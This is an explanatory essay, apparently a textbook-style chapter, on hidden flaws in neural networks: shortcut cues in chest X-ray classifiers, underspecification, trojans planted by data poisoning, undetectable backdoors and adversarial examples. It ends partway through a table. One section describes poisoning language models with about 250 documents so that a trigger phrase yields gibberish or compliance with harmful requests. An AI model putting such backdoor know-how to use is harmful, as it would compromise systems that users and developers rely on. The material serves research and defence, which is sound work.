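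DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test particular cues. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The test used a single pair of images, so the exact numbers mean little, but it shows directly that the marker changed the output. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds of a positive result.

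Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that was lost at new hospitals, but not how much of the remaining half came from cues like these.

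More recent evidence is less direct. The reversal that Salaudeen and colleagues found in chest X-rays in 2025 could have occurred because networks gained test accuracy by relying on hospital-specific cues, or because the hospitals label their images differently. It at least suggests that the problem did not end with the networks of 2018 and 2020.

### Equal scores from identical training

In the X-ray cases, the training data rewarded the wrong rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem that can arise even when the data do not favour the wrong rule. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks with about the same test score. Arbitrary details of training then determine which network the developer gets.

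In epidemiology, for example, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and a model with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair of values implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

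D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical code and data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, by repeating only the last stage of its training. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on the most severe distortions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

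| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation below the average would get about 17% of the pixelated pictures right, and a copy one standard deviation above it about 22%, although the two would score practically the same on ordinary pictures. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, and on the contrast test they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

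Even on ordinary pictures, networks with equal scores behaved differently. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers, on average, on 16% of the ImageNet test pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

The random seed does not explain most of the loss of accuracy, however. All 50 ResNet-50 copies did badly on ObjectNet, and their scores there differed by only a fraction of a point, which suggests that they shared weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues also found no clear correlation between the copies' ordinary scores and their scores on distorted pictures. This is consistent with the straight lines of Miller and colleagues, who compared models with widely different accuracies. When copies' ordinary scores differ by only a tenth of a point, the difference is mostly noise and gives almost no help in choosing between them.

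D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in a medical network intended for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test images. A clinic with such a camera could get a better or worse copy by chance, and the ordinary test would not reveal the difference.

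### Flaws that somebody plants

An attacker can also plant a wrong rule in a network. This flaw is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the input feature that activates it is called its trigger. One way to plant a trojan is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds to or alters the training data.

Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a small yellow square on the sign and labelled as a speed-limit sign. The training program can reduce the error on these pictures by making the yellow square count strongly towards "speed limit". No other training picture contains the square, so this change doesn't increase the error on the rest, and the thousands of ordinary stop signs keep the network accurate on signs without the square.

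A clean test set contains no yellow squares, so the network can get a normal score. If the developer makes the test set by splitting the poisoned collection at random, the result is no better. Some test pictures will then contain the square, but they will also carry the attacker's labels, and the test will count the network's wrong answers as right. (Researchers also plant trojans themselves, to check whether diagnostic tools can find them.)

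Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and even 0.1% of that text is a great deal, so poisoning one might seem impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the fixed-percentage assumption.

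Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable values). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted each model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

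Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure during training. When they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. But they did not test whether a trojan planted in the first stage of training survives developers' later safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. More complex behaviours might also need more poisoned documents. The finding shows that diluting the poison with more data is a poor defence, but it does not establish that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot.

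A customer who suspects a trojan could try testing the network more thoroughly or examining its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings neither would reveal it. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a network for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested.

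Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a step that checks whether the fine details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, the network gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. If the signatures are secure, someone who can only submit applications and see the results cannot feasibly find one on which the altered network differs from the original. This holds for any test set the bank could assemble. The construction works for any kind of model, but a bank that can inspect the network may find the extra step.

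The second result holds even when the bank has the full network and all its training data. The company follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. No efficient procedure can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, provided that certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type of network, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, the problem is finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph.

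This stronger guarantee covers only two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features (fixed random waves applied to the input) and one with a single hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues write that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is true when testers can see only a model's inputs and outputs. Their proof doesn't establish whether a company could hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep network, with many trained layers, from someone who can inspect the whole network.

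A bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can remove the backdoor's effect. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input will be, and an attacker who knows the defence can plan around it.

### Collecting a better test set

A better test set works well when the developer knows which cue the network might be using. The developer of the cow detector can test it on photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows. If accuracy collapses, the detector was relying on the background, and adding similar pictures to the training set can weaken this shortcut. When Zech and colleagues balanced the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the gap in performance between the ordinary test and the outside one almost disappeared. In *An Adversarial Approach for the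 Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a network to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and it did better at outside hospitals than a standard network.

All these repairs began with a cue that somebody had already identified. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a systematic version of this approach. It uses networks called "detectives", each of which responds to one named property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, other networks could use that property as a shortcut. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated, so careful data collection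 evidently helps. However, a sharpness detective cannot rule out a shortcut based on left-right markers, and someone has to think of the markers before building a detective for them.

Testing on data from a new place can sometimes reveal a problem that nobody has identified. The Indiana X-rays would have exposed the drop in performance even if Zech and colleagues had never heard of metal tokens. But this works only if the misleading cue happens to differ between the old place and the new one. The shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues worried about, such as the patient's sex, may be equally useful in both places, and an attacker's trigger will be missing from the data from both.

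Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that extra data do not necessarily prevent shortcuts in radiology. Carefully designed tests can contain shortcuts too. Researchers created the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, partly to avoid the shortcuts possible in earlier tests of machine intelligence. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found that it contained more shortcuts than its designers had realised.

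Another option is to start from the network's own errors instead of a list of suspected cues. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) did this in *Defuse* for a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% test accuracy. They used a second network to generate slightly altered versions of the training pictures, kept those the classifier got wrong and grouped similar mistakes. One group consisted of 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h. Nobody had to suspect this confusion beforehand, but a person still had to confirm that the generated pictures showed a 50.

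## What is an adversarial example, and what does it prove?

An adversarial example is an input that someone finds or builds by searching for one that makes the network fail. Slack and colleagues had to generate many altered pictures to find the speed-limit confusion. Someone who has a network's weights can search far more efficiently by calculating which changes to a picture will push the network's answer furthest from the right one.

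The search usually starts from an ordinary picture x with a correct label y. The goal is a change δ, the perturbation, that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, while the attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture. S is the set of permitted changes, usually every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount, ε. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes two other common limits, one on the number of pixels changed and one on the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer in advance. For example, to make the network classify a picture of a cat (the source class) as a dog (the target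 class), the attacker maximises the network's confidence in "dog".

The limit on the change also lets us label x + δ without a person having to check it. If x shows a cat and no permitted change could make it show anything else, the correct label is still "cat". *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a way to spread labels from known inputs to their close neighbours.

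Because adversarial examples are found by search rather than sampled like test pictures, a collection of them cannot be used to estimate how often a network will fail in use. The same is true of the pictures in ImageNet-A.

### One step along the gradient

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the current interest in deep networks. According to Serban and colleagues, Dalvi and others got spam past linear filters in 2004 by changing the text of the emails. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make an image network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the failures were not accidents of a single training run.

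Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights works for pixel values too. It gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each value, and the resulting list of numbers is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The method adds ε to every value whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε from every value whose increase would lower it:

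x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They set ε to 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. One type of network misclassified 0.94% of ordinary test digits but 89.4% of the altered ones, and its average confidence on the altered digits was 97.6%.

### Why random sampling misses what a search finds

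The simplest case is a classifier that computes one weighted sum and answers according to whether the total is high or low. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and an attacker may change each value by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, each value adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. The aligned change has about 388 times the effect of the random one, even though both are the same size at every pixel.

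If the score has to move by 1 to change the answer, the attacker needs only 53.3% of the signs to match those of the weights. Random signs match 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points, so 53.3% is nearly 26 standard deviations above the average. The chance of reaching it at random is below one in 10¹⁴⁴. An attacker can use the gradient to compute such a change in a single step, but no feasible number of random trials would find one.

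Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that adding random noise to the training digits made little difference to how often networks misclassified gradient-sign examples. A network trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of them, and one trained with random noise of any size up to 0.25 misclassified 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without noise in training.

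They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. Many deep networks divide the possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were right, a picture and its gradient-sign version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the path between them than in random directions. The weighted sum still shows why searching for adversarial examples works better than sampling at random, but it is probably not the whole reason that deep networks are so easy to attack.

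### Many small steps

A single large step is often a poor way to search for an adversarial example, because the gradient changes along the way. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% on one-step ImageNet examples when the permitted change, ε, ranged from 2 to 32 on the 255-step brightness scale, so allowing sixteen times as much change made little difference.

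Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also trained networks on the examples this method produces, to make the networks harder to attack.

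Even this search can miss failures. Finding the nearest failure is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly both before and after their attacks alter them within the permitted limit. A better attack can only lower this figure. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found less robust than first reported. Some defences had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, leaving the failures in place.

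RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tries to prevent such mistakes by testing every network with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 48.4% against 100 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.4% against AutoAttack.

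The table gives the leading entries on RobustBench in early April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. For ImageNet, it gives the average that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports for 30 networks on the leaderboard.

| Photographs | Largest permitted change per value | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading network | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
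| CIFAR-100, leading network | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Developers built all these networks to resist attack. The CIFAR-10 leader, which dates from 2024, still goes from right to wrong on about 20 in every 100 test pictures when an attacker changes them by at most 3% of the brightness range.

The second-placed CIFAR-10 network scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, higher than the leader. It ranks lower because the same network scored only 73.10% against a version of projected gradient descent adapted to its design.

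### A sticker that works in any scene

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can concentrate it in one place. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that would make a network answer "toaster" wherever it appeared. They looked for the patch p that solves

maximise E[log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))].

A rotates or resizes the patch by a transformation t, then pastes it into picture x at location l. E is the average over many pictures, locations and transformations. Because the program scores each candidate patch on this average, it favours patterns that work whatever the background. It improves the patch by following gradients, as in the other attacks, but doesn't limit how far the patch's pixels may change.

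The researchers printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and put it beside a banana. The network's answer changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. They also tested patches digitally on five ImageNet networks, pasting patches of each size at random places in 400 test pictures. A patch designed using four of the networks could fool the fifth, but it had to be fairly large to do so reliably. A photograph of a real toaster was much less effective at the same sizes. The printed patch fooled a commercial phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

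A successful patch is evidence of a flaw because it makes the network fail on a whole class of inputs, namely ordinary scenes that contain the patch. A perturbation made for one photograph may not work on another. Brown and colleagues chose the scenes at random, so the share in which the patch made the network fail estimates how often the network fails when the patch is present. Experiments on the network can't measure how often people will put such a patch in front of a camera.

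### What one example establishes

An adversarial example proves that the network fails on at least one input, if people agree on the right answer. They do agree when the input is a legible digit. The banana photograph is less simple, because it contains two things and the network can give only one label. "Toaster" is wrong because there was no toaster on the table, but it would be hard to call that answer a failure if the researchers had put a real one there.

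An adversarial example proves that a network can make an error, but not how often it does. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed how rare errors can be even when adversarial examples exist. They used an artificial task for which they could generate as many test inputs as they liked. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere the point was on.

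After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of three, its error rate was at most about 1.5 in ten million. The researchers then ran projected gradient descent from random points on the inner sphere, staying on the sphere so that every point they reached was a legitimate input for the task. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart. A typical input was therefore much closer to an error than to any of those other points, even though the test of 20 million points had found no errors.

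An adversarial example doesn't identify the cause of a failure either. In a second experiment, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used a network simple enough that they could reduce its rule to 500 coefficients. Such a network classifies every point correctly if all its coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. One trained on a million points made no errors on 20 million random ones, although 325 of its coefficients were outside that range. The errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out on a typical point, but not on an adversarial example. The researchers could trace the failure to particular coefficients only because the rule was simple.

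Goodfellow and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from adversarial examples: high-scoring classifiers are not learning the true concepts behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a "Potemkin village". One misclassified digit couldn't support that conclusion, because a network with a mostly sound rule also makes mistakes. The finding that the same simple procedure makes the network misclassify nine in ten test digits supports it much better, but doesn't show what the network has learned instead.

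Failing to find an adversarial example proves even less than finding one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that attacks cannot certify a network, because they provide no clear assurance when they find nothing. Certification would require formal verification, which either proves that no failure exists within a stated set of inputs or returns one.

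### Errors in noise and the nearest failure

A single adversarial example would be more informative if it were connected to errors that arise by chance. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports such a connection for random noise.

Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat in the neighbourhood of a picture, at distance d from it. Someone makes noisy copies of the picture by adding a random amount with standard deviation σ to each value. Noise moves a copy in all directions at once, but only movement towards the boundary can cause an error, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Solving for the distance gives

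d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error should therefore be about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. For one photo of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search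 for any error found one at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide for a single picture.

A theorem proves part of the relationship for any classifier. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not limit the clean picture's distance from an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a similar result for their spheres, where the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling this limit would require reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000.

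On this account, a network that makes a modest number of errors in noise can be expected to fail on some images very close to an ordinary picture, so such a failure needn't mean that anything is strange about the network. A developer who finds such a failure has some reason to expect trouble with grainy photographs too. The inference can fail, though. Ford and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. For a developer worried about noise, measuring accuracy on noisy pictures is easier and more direct than searching for adversarial examples.

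### The objection that real attackers don't do this

An attacker could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out. Either method works in any light and requires no invisible perturbation or knowledge of machine learning. Research on defences usually assumes that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would have to attack under those rules and didn't find a convincing one. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can evade copyright filters with obvious changes, such as cropping the video or filming a television screen, because their viewers tolerate the result.

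Attackers may not have to alter any inputs. They can submit ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong, which the paper calls the "test set attack". Users of a phone app that detected hot dogs did more or less this, and fooled it with things like a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. A defence that increases errors on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

A network that resists small changes can still fail on other kinds of changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They could make it fail on every digit by altering only the background and leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, within six tries half the time.

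Apruzzese and colleagues raise a related objection, that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify an attacker who had used gradients in a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives reasons specific to network intrusion detection: outsiders don't have the weights, can't freely query the system and can't change one feature of their traffic without affecting others. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a successful attacker has little reason to publish the method. But it fits the argument that easier attacks are available.

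In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with part of the paper. He argues that the total volume of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one. Gradient-sign examples make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, but for most undefended networks, anyone with the weights can produce one on demand. He also thinks it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present. In one comparison of three networks, a defended network was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

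The other reply is that adversarial examples can help diagnose a network's flaws even if no one would attack it. Serban and colleagues separate two reasons to care about adversarial examples: someone might exploit them, and they suggest that networks are not robust. Only the first reason depends on an attacker. Developers have the weights of their own networks, so they can compute the gradients needed to search for these examples themselves. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) argues that attacks reveal weaknesses that test accuracy alone can hide. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues don't dispute this, since they limit their criticism to work that claims to improve security.

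This answers the objection about attackers' methods, but it doesn't show that the failures matter in use. In the weighted-sum example, the chance that random noise would change the answer was below one in 10¹⁴⁴, so users won't encounter that perturbation by accident. Finding it helps a developer only if the flaw behind it also causes failures on more likely inputs.

Measurements by Ford and colleagues suggest that this is often so for random noise, but it may not be for other conditions. They found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small perturbations was only 55% accurate on pictures with the most severe change in contrast, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network. A developer who compared the two only on small perturbations would have picked the worse one for those pictures.

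A patch is more useful for diagnosis than pixel-level changes because it can be a physical object in front of a camera, and the developer can test for it and train against it. To learn from pixel-level changes, the developer has to work out what they have in common with pictures that users might send, and a list of 150,528 tiny changes in brightness is little help.

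## Why are adversarial examples hard for people to interpret?

A developer can isolate a perturbation by subtracting the original picture from the adversarial one, but the result is usually too faint to see. In a well-known example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a change that nobody would notice makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone (2018) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that such a change is often too small to alter any pixel a monitor displays.

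When the developer multiplies the differences enough to make them visible, they typically look like "random or mildly-textured noise", in the words of Casper and colleagues. Nothing in the noise resembles a gibbon. A person who studies it learns that the network is vulnerable to such changes, but so is nearly every ordinary image network.

### From one failure to a general statement

To act on a flaw, a developer needs a description such as "when a picture of A has property P, this network tends to classify it as B". The developer can then collect new pictures with P to check whether the network fails on them too, estimate how often P will occur in deployment, and add pictures with P to the training set. Each of these steps requires someone to recognise P in pictures that the attack did not alter.

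Adversarial noise is a list of pixel changes that the search computed for one picture, so it doesn't give the developer a property to look for in other pictures. According to Zhou and Firestone, slightly rotating or rescaling the altered picture usually restores the network's original answer. No user's photograph will contain the same changes, so the developer can't collect more cases or count them.

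Casper and colleagues name three difficulties with using optimised perturbations to learn about a network's flaws. The most obvious is that people often can't describe the perturbations. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) shows two patches that make a network mistake a bee for a fly. The patch optimised pixel by pixel has fine, high-contrast patterns and no coherent object. The other, made with an image generator, has coloured circles, so a developer would at least know what to look for in ordinary pictures.

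Even an accurate description of a patch may not explain the failure, because the patch may work through a pattern that the person overlooked. Zhou and Firestone think the sticker that makes networks classify images as toasters looks quite like a toaster. A developer might conclude that the network overreacts to toaster-like objects. But a photograph of a real toaster was much less effective at the same size, so the resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, when Casper, Nadeau and colleagues pasted small photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other pictures, the network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%. To confirm a description, the developer has to test it on new pictures that contain the described feature but none of the pixels that the search produced.

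Synthetic adversarial features may also be irrelevant to how a network fails in use. Casper and colleagues observe that deployed networks often fail because of unusual natural features or unusual combinations of them, such as the cow on a beach. Synthetic features are very different from these. A developer could describe a synthetic patch correctly and confirm that the description explains the failure, even if nothing like the patch would ever appear in a real image.

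### Features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive or make sense of. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and an attack can reverse some of these patterns with a tiny change. If they are right, better visualisation may not make the noise meaningful to people.

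Their definitions make this precise. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

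E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

The difference is easy to calculate when the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker who can change each value by ε can lower y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the correlation falls from ρ to ρ − ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose ε is 0.03 and two features both have ρ = 0.5. If the absolute weights of the first add up to 5, its correlation under attack is 0.35, and it still points to the right class. If those of the second add up to 100, its correlation falls to −2.5, and it points strongly to the wrong class. The two features are equally useful on ordinary pictures, so ordinary training does not favor the robust one.

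Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist using CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary network, then chose a target class for each training picture and added a small perturbation that made the network predict that class. They also replaced the picture's correct label with the target. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but its label might be "cat", and only the perturbation connects the picture with that label.

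They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts a subset of ImageNet into a few broad categories.

| Training pictures and labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
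| Perturbed towards a random class, with that class as the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class for each true class, with that class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a network that had seen only "mislabelled" dogs, ships and frogs under the label "cat" could still recognise many real cats. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore have contained patterns also found in real pictures of cats.

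The result in the last row is lower but more convincing. With random labels, a perturbation might nudge a robust feature slightly towards the new label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can move it by only 0.1 can't reverse it, but random labels start with no correlation to the feature, so even a small nudge gives a new network something to learn from. This nudge can't help when each class is given a fixed wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", for example, a network that learns from the visible dog will call real dogs cats. The network still got 43.7% of the clean pictures right, even though learning from the visible objects in its training set would lead to wrong answers.

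In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started with a network that had learned to resist adversarial examples by training on them. For each training picture x, they altered an unrelated picture until this network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same values for it as for x. An ordinary network trained on the altered pictures was accurate and had considerable resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, not just on the network's design.

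This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures from the last row of the table. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

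If this account is right, better tools alone would not make perturbations easy to describe. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, people can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the network. A method that turned the noise into a recognisable shape would do so by leaving out what the network had used.

People may be able to describe some non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attacker needs to alter only that small part, and what looks like noise may contain fragments of a recognisable object.

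### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He suspected that the standard search for adversarial examples also adds features of the target class. Planes usually appear against blue sky, for instance, so changing a picture of a dog until the network classifies it as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer.

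To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks on the same task as the network he wanted to attack. He then searched for a perturbation that would fool the attacked network f while the ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, kept giving the right answer:

minimise L(f(x + δ), target) + average of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y).

Making the picture look more like a plane would raise the loss of the ten other networks, so the search is restricted to weaknesses specific to f. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, changing every CIFAR-10 label to the next class in the list. The figures are for brightness changes of at most 8 on the 255-step scale.

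| | Standard search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the network they were made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
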